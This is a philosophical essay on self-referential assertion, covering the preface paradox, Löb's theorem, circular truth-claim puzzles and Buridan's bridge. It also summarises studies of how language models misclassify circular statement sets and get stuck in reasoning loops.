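It matters whether the question is about lies or falsehoods. In the version of the Moore story in Smullyan's *What Is the Name of This Book?*, Russell asks Moore whether he has ever lied, and Moore says "Yes". If Moore had never lied before and believed that his "Yes" was false, the "Yes" was a lie, and so it was true. This is not a contradiction, because a lie can be true by accident, as Ibbieta's was about the cemetery. But Moore would have to be unaware that he was lying, because otherwise he would see that his answer was true.

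### The author who expects mistakes

Speakers more commonly admit that their record probably contains errors. In the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson described in 1965, an author has checked every statement in her book and believes each of them. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers does too. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. As Williams notes, some philosophers conclude that rationality can require a person to have inconsistent beliefs.

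Suppose the author's book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has excellent reason to assert any one of them and equally good reason to expect at least one error.

The belief rule lets her assert everything in the book and the preface too. The knowledge rule doesn't, because she can't know each of 300 claims if one of them is false. Under the truth-only rule, she can't admit to an error in the book without breaking the rule somewhere. If the rest of the book contains an error, she has already broken the rule there. If it contains none, the preface is false and is her only violation. (If the preface also covers itself, then in the second case it is a liar sentence.)

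The author does better to write "There is about a 95% chance that this book contains an error". That can be true even if the book has no errors, and it tells readers what they need to know. One of the norms that Williams proposes for belief also allows her to admit that the book probably contains an error. It forbids a person to hold a *specific* belief that she could reasonably be expected to recognise as false, and the author cannot say which of her 300 claims is wrong.

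### The conceited reasoner

The author's opposite is someone who believes that he is never wrong. Smullyan calls such a person *conceited*. In *Forever Undecided*, a logician visits the island of knights and knaves and believes what he has heard about its inhabitants. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the logician is conceited, he can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the native is a knave. Then his statement is false, so at some point I will believe that he is a knight.
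2. Whatever I believe is true. So he is a knight, which contradicts line 1.
3. Therefore he is a knight.

The logician now believes that the native is a knight. The native said this would never happen, so he spoke falsely and is a knave. By trusting his own accuracy, the logician has acquired a false belief. If he had been accurate without assuming so, he could not have used line 2. He would never have formed an opinion about the native, who would then have been a knight.

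Much less self-confidence can have a similar effect. Suppose the logician assumes only that he will never believe something while also believing that he doesn't believe it. He can reason that if he came to believe that the native is a knight, he would also believe what the native said, namely that he doesn't believe it. He has assumed that he will never be in that state, so he concludes that he will never believe that the native is a knight. But that is what the native said, so he concludes that the native is a knight. He now believes that the native is a knight and also believes that he doesn't believe it, which he had assumed would never happen.

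Smullyan advises visitors to stop believing the rules of the island. This works because visitors learned from other people that the native must be a knight or a knave, and those people could be wrong. A system that proves theorems of arithmetic can't avoid the problem this way, because arithmetic contains a sentence that the system proves equivalent to the claim that the system can't prove that sentence.

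### Löb's theorem

Suppose a speaker asserts exactly what she can prove, and her methods of proof are sound, so everything she asserts is true. For any sentence p, the claim "If I assert p, then p" is then true, and she might want to assert it to reassure her listeners. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that she can assert this claim only if she already asserts p. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states the theorem in terms of trust: if a proof system trusts itself about a statement, it can immediately prove that statement.

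If the speaker can prove that the shop is open, she can also prove "If I assert that the shop is open, then it is open", because the second half is true whether or not she asserts it. More surprisingly, if she could prove the conditional without having any proof about the shop, she could use it to prove that the shop is open without going to look.

The theorem needs four assumptions about her, besides ordinary logic:

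- If she can prove something, she can also prove that she can prove it.
- She can prove that the previous assumption holds for her.
- She can prove that if she can prove both "if p, then q" and p, she can prove q.
- Her language allows sentences that refer to her own proofs, including, through a construction like Smullyan's norm, sentences about themselves.

Smullyan calls a reasoner who satisfies the first three a reasoner of type 4. Since the speaker asserts exactly what she can prove, we can write "assert" for "can prove". Let p be "The shop is open", and let K be the sentence "If I assert K, then the shop is open". The proof has six steps:

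1. Suppose she asserts K. Then she asserts "If I assert K, then the shop is open", because that is K.
2. She also asserts "I assert K", by the first assumption.
3. From these two she can infer that the shop is open, so she asserts that too. She can carry out this reasoning about herself, so she can prove "If I assert K, then I assert that the shop is open".
4. Suppose she can also prove "If I assert that the shop is open, then it is open". Putting this together with line 3, she can prove "If I assert K, then the shop is open".
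5. But that is K. So she has proved K, and by the first assumption she can prove "I assert K".
6. From lines 4 and 5 she can prove that the shop is open.

Only line 4 uses her trust in herself, and only for one sentence. If she trusted herself about every sentence, she could prove every sentence, including false ones.

If we let p be "Two and two make five", we get Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She can prove that two and two don't make five, so for her, "I never assert that two and two make five" is equivalent to "If I assert that two and two make five, then they do". If she could assert either, then by Löb's theorem she would also assert that two and two make five. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* reaches the same result directly from a Gödel sentence G, which is true if and only if the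 system cannot prove it. The system can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove G. If it could also prove its consistency, it could prove that it cannot prove G, and from that it could prove G. But a consistent system cannot prove G.

She also cannot safely say that she is inconsistent. Smullyan shows in *Forever Undecided* that a reasoner of this kind never comes to believe either that he is consistent or that he is inconsistent, if he is in fact consistent and is *stable*, meaning that he believes a thing whenever he believes that he believes it.

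Logicians who model belief run into the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that an agent's logic is inconsistent if Löb's theorem holds for the agent's beliefs and the logic also includes the principle that those beliefs are consistent. The paper argues against dropping the principle, because the logic would then merely describe the psychology of agents who sometimes contradict themselves, rather than how to reason correctly. It looks instead for axioms that don't imply Löb's theorem. This approach has a drawback too, because earlier work had shown that agents who satisfy Löb's theorem can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

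Löb's theorem applies to a speaker who asserts everything she can prove and nothing else. Most people assert things they can't prove, such as that it is raining, and no one asserts everything that follows from what she has proved. The theorem does show that an ordinary honest person can't support a general guarantee of her own soundness by the same methods of proof that the guarantee is about, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to call herself reliable.

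### Speaking only about the past

The easiest remedy is to leave the present statement out. If the speaker has said today only that the shop is open, the train has left and it is raining, and all three are true, then "Everything I said today before this was true" is an ordinary truth, and all the rules permit it. The speaker can then add "and that was true as well". Each remark refers only to earlier ones, much as each of Tarski's truth predicates applies only to sentences at lower levels.

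Löb's theorem also doesn't prevent a speaker from saying that her past assertions are true. If she asserted three sentences because she had proved them, she can prove each of them again and so can say that all three are true. But she lacks a proof that covers sentences she hasn't proved yet.

An assurance that covers only a speaker's earlier statements is of limited use to a listener, who usually wants to know whether to believe her next one.

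A speaker can sometimes make a true claim about all her statements, including the present one, if she claims only that most of them are true. Suppose that after three true statements she says "Most of what I say today is true". At least three of her four statements are true whatever the status of the fourth, so the fourth is true too. If only two of the earlier three were true, the claim would be a truth-teller sentence, because most of her statements would be true only if the claim itself were. A speaker with a good enough record can therefore truthfully say that she is mostly right and count that remark, but she can't rely on her record in this way to say that she is always right, even if it is perfect.

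### Evidence instead of proof

The speaker might base her claim on experience. If people have checked a thousand of her statements and found three mistakes, she has good evidence that her next statement will be true. Löb's theorem concerns what she can prove, so it doesn't prevent her from saying this.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutton argues that we cannot assert even our own consistency, because the probability that we are inconsistent is above zero. He thinks anyone who claims to be consistent claims to be infallible and ignores counter-arguments "to the point of irrationality". Lucas answered that perhaps we have to assume our consistency before we can think about anything, rather than establish it from evidence. He also distinguished between making mistakes and being content with them. People who notice a contradiction in their views generally try to get rid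 of it, whereas a system that was inconsistent as a matter of policy would not.

Lucas's answer may justify relying on one's own consistency, but it gives the speaker little basis for asserting it. As the encyclopedia notes, we could be obliged to assume that we are consistent and still be inconsistent. Hutton's argument seems to require too much certainty. Most things that people properly assert have some chance of being false, and it isn't obvious why a claim about oneself should meet a higher standard. The preface paradox is a better reason for caution, because small risks of error add up over many statements.

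*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a deliberately weaker kind of self-trust. It discusses a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and returns an estimate, which further arguments can change. If an estimator that trusts itself is shown that some argument would make it raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate even before seeing the argument. The paper finds it plausible that Löb's theorem doesn't apply here, although this resembles the self-trust that the theorem causes problems for. The estimator treats the existence of the argument as a reason that other considerations could outweigh. Treating it this way doesn't mean assigning a high probability to the conditional "If some argument leads me to a high estimate, the quantity is high", and Löb's proof depends on a conditional of that sort.

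The speaker can take the same attitude by saying, "If I say the shop is open, that is a good reason to think so." This is weaker than "If I say the shop is open, it is open", but a listener can still act on it, and can change her mind if she finds the door locked.

### Leaving it to someone else

A colleague can say "Everything she says is true" without talking about himself. If all her statements are about shops and trains and all of them are true, his statement is true too. Similarly, a stronger formal system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is consistent. Lucas cited Gerhard Gentzen's proof that elementary number theory is consistent, which uses methods from outside that theory. He conceded that those methods must be consistent as well, and one can question whether they are. It is also unclear how people could prove their own consistency from outside their own minds.

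The speaker and her colleague might try to stop the regress by vouching for each other. If each says only "Everything my colleague says is true", their two sentences together form a truth-teller. The result is worse if both assert exactly what they can prove. Suppose that each can follow the other's proofs and that, for every p, each asserts "If my colleague asserts p, then p". The speaker can reason that if she asserts p, her colleague can check her proof and prove that she asserts p. Since he trusts her, he will assert p too, and since she trusts him, p must be true. She has now proved "If I assert p, then p" for every p, so by Löb's theorem she asserts everything. To avoid this, her colleague can vouch for her only if she doesn't vouch for him.

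### Approximate self-knowledge

A speaker who reports probabilities can describe herself more fully if she gives up a little precision. In a 2013 draft on the definability of truth in probabilistic logic, Paul Christiano and three co-authors considered a system that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. They proposed that if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system should be certain that it does, and proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities can meet this requirement.

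The word "strictly" prevents the paradox. Let X be the sentence "The probability I assign to X is less than 0.5". If the system assigned X a probability below 0.5, it would be certain that it did, and so would have to assign X a probability of 1. If it assigned a probability above 0.5, it would be certain that X is false, and so would have to assign X a probability of 0. The only value left is exactly 0.5. There the requirement doesn't make the system certain whether its probability is below 0.5, because any range that strictly contains 0.5 also contains numbers on both sides of it. The system can know its probability for X to any number of decimal places, but it can't be certain of the exact value.

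*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves a similar result for *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that keep revising their probabilities as they work out more consequences of what they know. Suppose such a reasoner gives rain a probability of 0.7, and we ask it whether that probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. The theorem guarantees that the reasoner is nearly certain of the correct answer as long as the probability is not within a margin of error of either boundary. Over time, the margin and the remaining doubt both shrink towards zero.

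To illustrate what happens at a boundary, the paper describes a claim that is true if and only if a brain scanner finds, at ten o'clock, that you believe it with less than 80% confidence. If your confidence were clearly below 80%, you could tell that the claim would be true and would become more confident, and if it were clearly above, you would become less confident. As ten o'clock approaches, your confidence moves above and below 80% by smaller and smaller amounts, until you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on. You then think the claim is about 80% likely to be true, which is consistent with your confidence in it.

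These results let a speaker say almost exactly how confident she is, even about sentences that mention her confidence. They don't show whether her confidence is justified. "I am nearly certain that I put the chance of rain at about 70%" can be an accurate report from someone whose forecasts are terrible. She has to check the weather records before she can say that it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she says 70%.

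## Can checking a statement before making it go on for ever?

A speaker who wants to say that it rained on Tuesday can settle the matter by looking in the weather records. If she wants to say that her colleague's last remark was true, she has to find out what he said and check that. His remark may have been about a third person's remark, which may have been about the statement she is about to make. A duty to check every statement before making it can therefore lead her in a circle, and whether she gets an answer depends on how she checks.

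### Where the look-up ends

The obvious way for an agent to check a statement is to look up whatever it mentions. To check "The shop is open", she goes to the shop. To check "Ben's statement is true", she looks up Ben's statement, and if Ben said that the shop is open, she again goes to the shop. The look-up ends when every path has led to an ordinary fact, and she can then use those facts to work out whether the original statement is true.

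An agent may be able to finish checking a self-referential sentence on one day but not on another. Suppose the sentence is "The shop is open and this sentence is true", and the agent checks the first half first. If the shop is closed, the first half is false, so the whole sentence is false and the agent can stop. If the shop is open, the agent must also check the second half, which leads back to the whole sentence, so checking this way never ends.

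In some sets, no path leads out to a fact at all. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives this example:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false, but B is true."

To check A, the speaker has to look up B. To check B she has to look up C, and to check C she has to look up A and B again, so she could go round for ever. This shows only that the method gives no answer, not that the three statements contradict each other, even though checking a liar sentence, which does contradict itself, also goes in a circle. Bae compares the method to solving x = 2x − 3 by replacing the x on the right with 2x − 3. That gives x = 4x − 9, then x = 8x − 21, and so on for ever, although x = 3 is a solution.

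### Trying all eight assignments

Three statements can be marked true or false in eight ways. For each way, the table shows which marks conflict with what the statements say.

| A | B | C | Marks that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | B and C |
| true | true | false | none |
| true | false | true | A and C |
| true | false | false | A and B |
| false | true | true | A and B |
| false | true | false | A and C |
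| false | false | true | C |
| false | false | false | B |

The only consistent assignment makes A and B true and C false. If B were false, C would be true, but C can be true only if B is true. So B is true, which makes A true and C false.

Revising a guess, as Gupta and Belnap do, doesn't find this answer. Suppose the speaker guesses that all three are true. Working out what each statement would then amount to, she gets A true and the other two false. From there she gets only B true, and from there all three true again. Every initial guess except the correct one ends up in this same cycle. (Revision does better with Kripke's example "Either this sentence or its negation is true", which comes out true after one step whatever the guess.)

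A, B and C have only one consistent assignment of truth values, and in it A is true. It is open to dispute whether that is enough to make A true, as it was for Ann and Ben, so a speaker under the truth-only rule may still hesitate to assert A. But she would certainly be wrong to say that A, B and C have no consistent assignment.

### What it costs to stop

One remedy is to limit the look-up. If the set of statements is finite, the speaker doesn't need an arbitrary limit. She can follow Kripke's step-by-step procedure and stop after the first round that marks no new statements. Each earlier round marks at least one, so there can't be more of these rounds than there are statements. With A, B and C, she stops after one round, having marked none of them.

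The limit is harder to choose if she doesn't know how many statements there are. If a diary has no last page and every entry reads "Tomorrow's entry is true", the look-up never returns to an entry she has already seen, so watching for repeats doesn't help. If she gives up after ten look-ups, she will stop checking the diary, but she will also give up on a chain of twelve remarks before reaching the last one, which says the shop is open.

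She learns more by searching all the assignments, because she finds out whether a set has no consistent assignment, exactly one, or several. But each extra statement doubles the number of assignments, so ten statements have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. Shortcuts like the one for B often help, but nobody has found one that is fast for every set. She also needs to know every relevant statement. Jones would have had to know everything Nixon had said about Watergate before he could search for a consistent assignment that included his own remark.

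The policy that takes the least effort is to assert nothing that the look-up has left unsettled. It can't lead the speaker to break the no-falsehood rule or the truth-only rule. The table shows what she gives up by following it.

| Statement | Result of look-up | Result of search | If she asserts only what look-up settles as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben's statement is true" (Ben said the shop is open, and it is) | true | true | she asserts it |
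| A, in the set of three | unsettled | true in the only consistent assignment | she stays silent |
| truth-teller sentence | unsettled | two consistent assignments | she stays silent |
| liar sentence | unsettled | no consistent assignment | she stays silent |

The policy treats A like a liar sentence, which is a loss if one thinks A is true. It also prevents her from saying "My check will not settle this statement as true", which is true for the same reason as the sentence that Smullyan's machine cannot print. She can still say afterwards that her check didn't settle A, because that is an ordinary report of what happened. But she must not call A false or contradictory just because it is unsettled.

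A reasonable compromise is for the agent to look up what it can, search any small sets that remain, and say nothing about the rest. The search is worth doing only when somebody needs the answer.

### The key and the dagger

A listener can't learn anything about the world just by finding a consistent assignment of truth values. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *The Parable of the Dagger*, adapted from a puzzle by Smullyan, a jester overlooks this.

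The jester first gives the king a puzzle in which one of two boxes contains gold and the other an angry frog. Each box has a complicated inscription about the contents and about which inscription is false, and the jester tells the king that exactly one inscription is true. If so, there are two consistent solutions, one for each choice of the true inscription, and both put the frog in the first box. The king could therefore have found the gold without working out which inscription was true, but he opens the wrong box, finds the frog and has the jester thrown in the dungeon.

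The next day the king shows the jester two boxes of his own, one with the key to his chains and the other with a dagger for his heart. The first box reads "Either both inscriptions are true, or both inscriptions are false." The second reads "This box contains the key." The jester reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the first inscription is true. Then the two inscriptions are either both true or both false, so the second is true as well.
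2. Suppose the first inscription is false. Then exactly one of them is true, and it must be the second.
3. Either way, the second box contains the key.

He opens the second box and finds the dagger. When he protests that this is logically impossible, the king answers that he simply wrote the inscriptions and then put the dagger in.

If the key had been in the second box, the second inscription would have been true, and the first could have been either true or false without contradiction, like a truth-teller sentence. But the dagger was in the second box, so the second inscription was false, and the first was true if and only if it was false, like a liar sentence. The jester's mistake was to draw a conclusion about the boxes by assuming that the inscriptions had consistent truth values. Buridan's proof that God exists contains the same mistake.

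The king had promised nothing about the inscriptions. If he had guaranteed that each was either true or false, the jester's argument would have been sound. If the king had asserted them himself, and the jester knew that he followed the truth-only rule, the second inscription would have been enough on its own.

Two puzzles in Smullyan's book isolate this difference. In both, a suitor has to find a portrait, and the first box reads "The portrait is not in here". In one puzzle, the second box states that exactly one of the two statements is true. In the other, every box comes from one of two makers, one who inscribes only truths and another only falsehoods, and the second box states that the truthful maker labelled exactly one of the two boxes. The same reasoning seems to place the portrait in the first box in both puzzles.

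With the two makers, the reasoning is correct. If the portrait were in the second box, the first inscription would be true, so the truthful maker must have written it. If he had also written the second inscription, it would be false, and if the other maker had written it, it would be true. Neither could have written it, so the suitor can rule out the second box. In the puzzle without makers, anyone can write the inscriptions and put the portrait where he likes. Smullyan says of such inscriptions that "these sentences won't convey any information whatsoever", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The Parable of the Dagger*.

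Readers of the story disagree about whether the king lied. One argues that the jester's game had already made inscriptions part of the puzzle, so the king asserted only what he said aloud, which was true. Another says the king lied, because he wrote the inscriptions himself and the second one was inaccurate. A third thinks it depends on whether people expect the statement to be true, so giving someone a false legal notice is lying but setting a puzzle with false inscriptions is not. If the inscriptions were only part of a puzzle, the king kept the truth-only rule, but he hardly kept the intent rule, since he chose inscriptions that would send a logician to the wrong box.

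### Language models and circular sets

Bae tested whether language models mistake circular statements for contradictions when their truth is only unsettled. This is hard to test with puzzles about knights and knaves, because every speaker in them makes a claim about who tells the truth. A model that does badly might be struggling with the circularity or just with a hard puzzle.

The main test used 56 circular sets of four to six statements. In each set, the model had to classify one statement that look-up could not settle. The model's instructions were to consider all assignments of true and false and to classify the statement as true, false, underdetermined (if it is true in some consistent assignments and false in others) or inconsistent (if there is no consistent assignment). Every set had exactly one consistent assignment, so "inconsistent" was always the wrong answer.

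Bae paired each set with two others that had the same solution. A *grounded twin* replaces enough of the references with fixed truth values to break the circle. In the example of A, B and C, B could instead state something plainly true, which would make A true and C false. A *constraint twin* expresses the same conditions without any statements about truth. For example, "A says that B is true" becomes the two conditions "bit A is 0 or bit B is 1" and "bit A is 1 or bit B is 0".

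Four openly available models took the test. The table gives the percentage of answers that were "inconsistent" and the percentage that were correct, calculated from Bae's counts.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded | "Inconsistent": constraint | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 71 | 13 |
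| Llama-3.2-11B | 55 | 44 | 23 | 16 | 38 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 83 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 1 | 5 | 64 | 98 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 9 | 32 | 72 | 18 |

On average, the models wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular sets than for their grounded twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). The difference was in the same direction for all four models, but it was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-11B. It was about as large when Bae replaced true and false statements with registers that are on or off, so the word "true" doesn't explain it. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain it either, because the difference was 37.1 points when the circular sets were compared with grounded sets that were about equally predictable as text to each model.

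Restating a set as constraints cut the false alarms by 36.4 points but also lowered accuracy from 32% to 18%. The models' most common error became answering "underdetermined". They also recognised fewer real contradictions. On the 36 sets with no consistent assignment, the share of correct "inconsistent" answers fell from 64% to 16%. Bae suggests giving the constraints to a separate solver program, which seems sensible because a solver can search the assignments without guessing from the wording.

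Bae's proposed explanation is that models treat any circle of truth claims they can't settle as a sign of contradiction. This shortcut gives the right answer for a liar sentence but the wrong one for A, B and C. Models that use it would do well on a test made up only of real paradoxes, so Bae recommends also including circular sets that have a solution.

A smaller test with 64 items in ordinary English covered self-reference that look-up can settle. Models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points less often for these items than for self-referring items that look-up can't settle, although the correct answers were the same. The result is hard to interpret because most of the difference came from items like "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false". That sentence contradicts itself, but it has a consistent value, namely false. Qwen3-VL-8B identified every liar and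 truth-teller sentence correctly but still called all eight such items inconsistent. People might well also confuse contradicting itself with having no consistent value.

### What happened inside the models

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Bae used simple sums, half of them true and half false, to find the direction in which these numbers differ between true and false statements. Bae then tested whether the same direction revealed the answer to a puzzle just after the model had read the question.

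For grounded twins, the score partly revealed the answer. A randomly chosen puzzle with the answer "true" scored higher than one with the answer "false" in 69% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the model. For circular sets, the figure was 44% to 51%, no better than chance. It was only slightly higher for constraint twins, at 52% to 60%, yet the models rarely answered "inconsistent" to these. So a model's failure to work out the answer by that point can't explain the false alarms on its own. The circular references to truth seem to matter too.

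Several of Bae's predictions failed. Circular sets did not cause larger changes in the models' later layers, which would have suggested continued revision. The models' attention was spread over slightly less of the text, not more. Bae had also expected constraint twins to resemble grounded twins internally, but the answer was about as hard to read from the models' internal numbers for constraint twins as for circular sets. Finally, Bae left out each of the four models in turn, trained a program to recognise circular sets from the internal numbers of the other three, and tested it on the one left out. It worked reliably on only one of the four.

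The study is a preprint by a single author, and the models it tested are fairly small or old by 2026 standards. None was designed for long reasoning, and the most accurate, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed one of the two smallest effects, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae ran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of the final answers stayed the same. The average difference between circular sets and grounded twins remained, at 30.5 points compared with 27.3 for the same prompts in batches. In the main test, though, look-up couldn't settle any of the circular sets, so the test doesn't show whether the errors came from the circularity or from look-up not being enough.

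### Reasoning that repeats itself

A model can also fail by never reaching an answer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems that tend to make models repeat themselves, including 100 puzzles about people who call one another liars. In one of these, twelve people make statements such as "B is lying" and "At least eight people are lying". The puzzle has two consistent solutions. Either only B, C, G and L tell the truth, or only A, D, F, G and I do.

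The model Qwen3-32B found two valid assignments, then wrote that "it's more likely that I made a mistake" because this was a puzzle. It looked for the mistake, arrived at the same two assignments, and went on repeating nearly the same sentences. The search had already succeeded, but the model looped because it assumed that there had to be exactly one solution, whereas the jester's mistake was to assume that there had to be at least one.

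At a moderate randomness setting, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got stuck in loops of whole sentences on 45% of the 700 problems, compared with 4% for Qwen3-32B. The rate was 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, with extended reasoning switched on. These figures combine the liar puzzles with long division, the Tower of Hanoi and other tasks, so they don't show how often circular statements cause loops. The category called "Logical Paradox" consists of puzzles about working out hidden numbers and has no liar sentences.

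More randomness helps a model get out of a loop. The small DeepSeek model's looping rate was 61% at the lowest randomness setting and 4% at the highest. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that every model it tested looped at low randomness, and that smaller models in a family looped more. But a model that gets out of a loop by chance still has to find the right answer.

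There is no known published test of the leading 2026 models on circular sets or liar sentences, and no known measurement of how often paradoxes in particular cause runaway reasoning. Among the nearest studies, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gave models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as finding a married bachelor, and recorded whether they described inner experiences. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) includes Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 in a test of Moore's paradox, where the speaker's words and beliefs clash without any circular look-up.

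A limit on reasoning time may prevent few correct answers in practice. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that one small model's answers to hard problems were correct 88% of the time when they took fewer than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.6% of the time when they took between 10,000 and 25,000. A fixed limit of 10,000 tokens would have lost almost none of that model's correct answers. However, those were general reasoning problems, and a large circular set may need a long search.

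Duan and colleagues monitored a model's internal numbers for signs that it was about to loop, so that they could stop the loop before it began. Across eight models, their detector caught between 64% and 76% of sentence loops in advance, but it also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of the problems where the model would not have looped. After an alarm, they inserted an instruction to conclude and answer. Between 66% and 88% of the looping runs then finished their reasoning within about 4,000 tokens. They counted these runs as successes whether or not the answer was right.

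## What if the speaker must answer, and the answer decides the facts?

Duan and colleagues made looping models stop and answer, which assumes that an acceptable answer exists. A speaker who must reply can't keep her rule by staying silent, and every reply open to her may be false. This can happen when the question is partly about her reply.

### A question with no truthful yes or no

Suppose someone asks the speaker "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and accepts only "yes" or "no". If she says "yes", she falsely claims that her answer is "no", and if she says "no", she falsely claims that it isn't. The no-falsehood rule and the truth-only rule therefore each forbid both replies, so she can follow her rule only by breaking her duty to answer.

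Either reply would be plainly false, and anyone who heard it could check, so neither is a liar sentence. The difficulty disappears if she may give a third reply, such as "I will not answer yes or no", which is true because she says it instead of "yes" or "no". The questioner might then ask, "Will you either answer 'no' or refuse to answer yes or no?" "Yes" and "no" would both be false again, but the third reply would still be true. A listener could work out that "yes" would have described what she did, but she has not denied it.

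"Will you answer 'yes' to this question?" has the opposite problem. Either "yes" or "no" would be truthful, so the rule doesn't determine which she should say.

Logicians have used such questions to solve a puzzle that the philosopher George Boolos called the hardest ever. Three gods, True, False and Random, answer yes-or-no questions with "da" and "ja", and you don't know which word means "yes". You have three questions to find out which god is which. As *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever can be solved in no less than three admissible questions* (2018) explains, True cannot answer when asked whether he will reply with his word for "no". False can give either reply, since both are false, so a failure to answer can help identify the god. Two yes-or-no questions allow only four combinations of answers, too few to distinguish the six possible orders of the gods. If a god may also fail to answer,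 two questions allow nine combinations. According to *The hardest logic puzzle ever becomes even tougher* (2012), Rabern and Rabern, and later Uzquiano, found solutions that use two self-referential questions.

One way to block this shortcut is to allow only *admissible* questions, which the god will answer with "da" or "ja". The 2012 paper considers adding a default instead, so that a god who can't give an answer says "no". But then True answers "no" to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", and that answer is false because he did answer "no". A drafter who adds a default like this guarantees a reply, but makes the speaker break the rule against false statements on questions like this one.

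### The bridge and the gallows

In one of Buridan's puzzles, Plato guards a bridge that Socrates wants to cross. Plato promises to let Socrates cross if the first thing Socrates says is true, and to throw him into the water if it is false. Socrates says, "You will throw me into the water."

| What Socrates says | If Plato throws him in | If Plato lets him cross |
|---|---|---|
| "You will throw me into the water" | true, so Plato breaks his promise | false, so Plato breaks his promise |
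| "You will let me cross" | false, so Plato keeps his promise | true, so Plato keeps his promise |

Socrates's statement has an ordinary truth value once Plato acts. The problem is that Plato cannot keep his whole promise, though he could have kept either half alone. If he had promised just to let truthful people cross, he could let Socrates cross, because the statement would then be false and the promise would not cover it. If he had promised just to throw in people who speak falsely, he could throw Socrates in, because the statement would then be true. The exact truth rule has the same flaw, since it permits as well as forbids.

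Miguel de Cervantes included a version in *Don Quixote* in which the speaker's life is at stake. A law requires everyone who crosses a bridge to swear where they are going. Judges let those who swear truly pass and hang those who swear falsely. One man swears that he is going to die on the gallows beside the bridge. Sancho Panza, the governor, suggests letting the part of the man that swore truly pass and hanging the part that lied. His questioner objects that dividing the man would kill him and satisfy neither half of the law. Sancho then decides that the arguments on both sides are equally strong and that they should let the man go, since doing good is more praiseworthy than doing evil.

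Philosophers disagree about Plato's case. Buridan held that until Plato acts, nobody can determine whether Socrates's statement is true, and that Plato has no obligation to keep a promise he made carelessly and cannot fulfil. Dale Jacquette argues that Plato may either let Socrates cross or throw him into the water without breaking his word, because the promise covered only statements that are clearly and unconditionally true or false. He asks what Plato would have had to do if Socrates had said nothing, or had stated an unproved mathematical conjecture. Joseph Ulatowski thinks Plato should be cautious and let Socrates cross.

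Jacquette's reading lets Plato stay honest by narrowing the promise, but it may narrow it too much. "I will reach the other side" also depends on what Plato does, so the promise might not cover that statement either. Buridan's verdict on the promise is easier to defend because it requires no special theory of truth. Plato can't keep both halves of the promise, so he needs a reason other than the promise for his choice, and Sancho and Ulatowski each offer one.

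Michael Clark suggests a better statement for Socrates, which amounts to "Either this is false and you will throw me in, or it is true and you won't." If it is true, the second alternative must hold, so Plato doesn't throw him in. If it is false, both alternatives are false, and the first can be false only if Plato doesn't throw him in. So Socrates seems to be safe, but only on the assumption that the statement is either true or false. If Plato throws him in, it becomes a liar sentence, and if Plato lets him cross, it becomes a truth-teller. The jester who found the dagger made the same assumption about the inscriptions on his boxes.

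The judges in *Don Quixote* would have an easier case if the law punished lies instead of falsehoods. If the man sincerely expected to hang, they would free him, and his oath would be an honest mistake. If he expected to go free, they would hang him, and his lie would turn out to be true, like Ibbieta's. But a traveller who knew the law and trusted the judges to read his mind correctly could not settle on either expectation, because each would lead to the opposite outcome.

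### Asking a guard for your weight

Some questions about a speaker's own answers have a truthful reply. In a well-known puzzle, two guards stand before two doors, one of which leads to safety. One guard always tells the truth and the other always lies, and you may ask one of them a single question. You can ask which door the other guard would call safe, then take the opposite door.

In *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight*, Mossel and Schreiber (2025) change the puzzle so that you want to find out your weight. This is harder because a liar can choose among many wrong numbers and may choose a different one each time. They assume that both guards must answer from a fixed set, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and that the liar might give any wrong number in the set if you asked him your weight. You then ask a guard for an answer he could give if you asked him your weight.

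Suppose you weigh 70 kilograms, and you ask a guard to name an answer he could give if asked your weight. The truth-teller could answer only 70, so he says 70. The liar could answer any number except 70. If he named one of those numbers, he would be telling the truth about what he could answer, so to lie he must say 70. You learn your weight from either guard.

The truth-teller can answer because the request concerns what he could say about an ordinary fact, your weight. To check his reply, we can weigh you and work out what he could truthfully say. A small change to the request removes this connection. If you said "Name a number that you will give in reply to this request", any number would be a truthful reply. If you said "Name a number that you will not give in reply to this request", he could not truthfully reply with any number.

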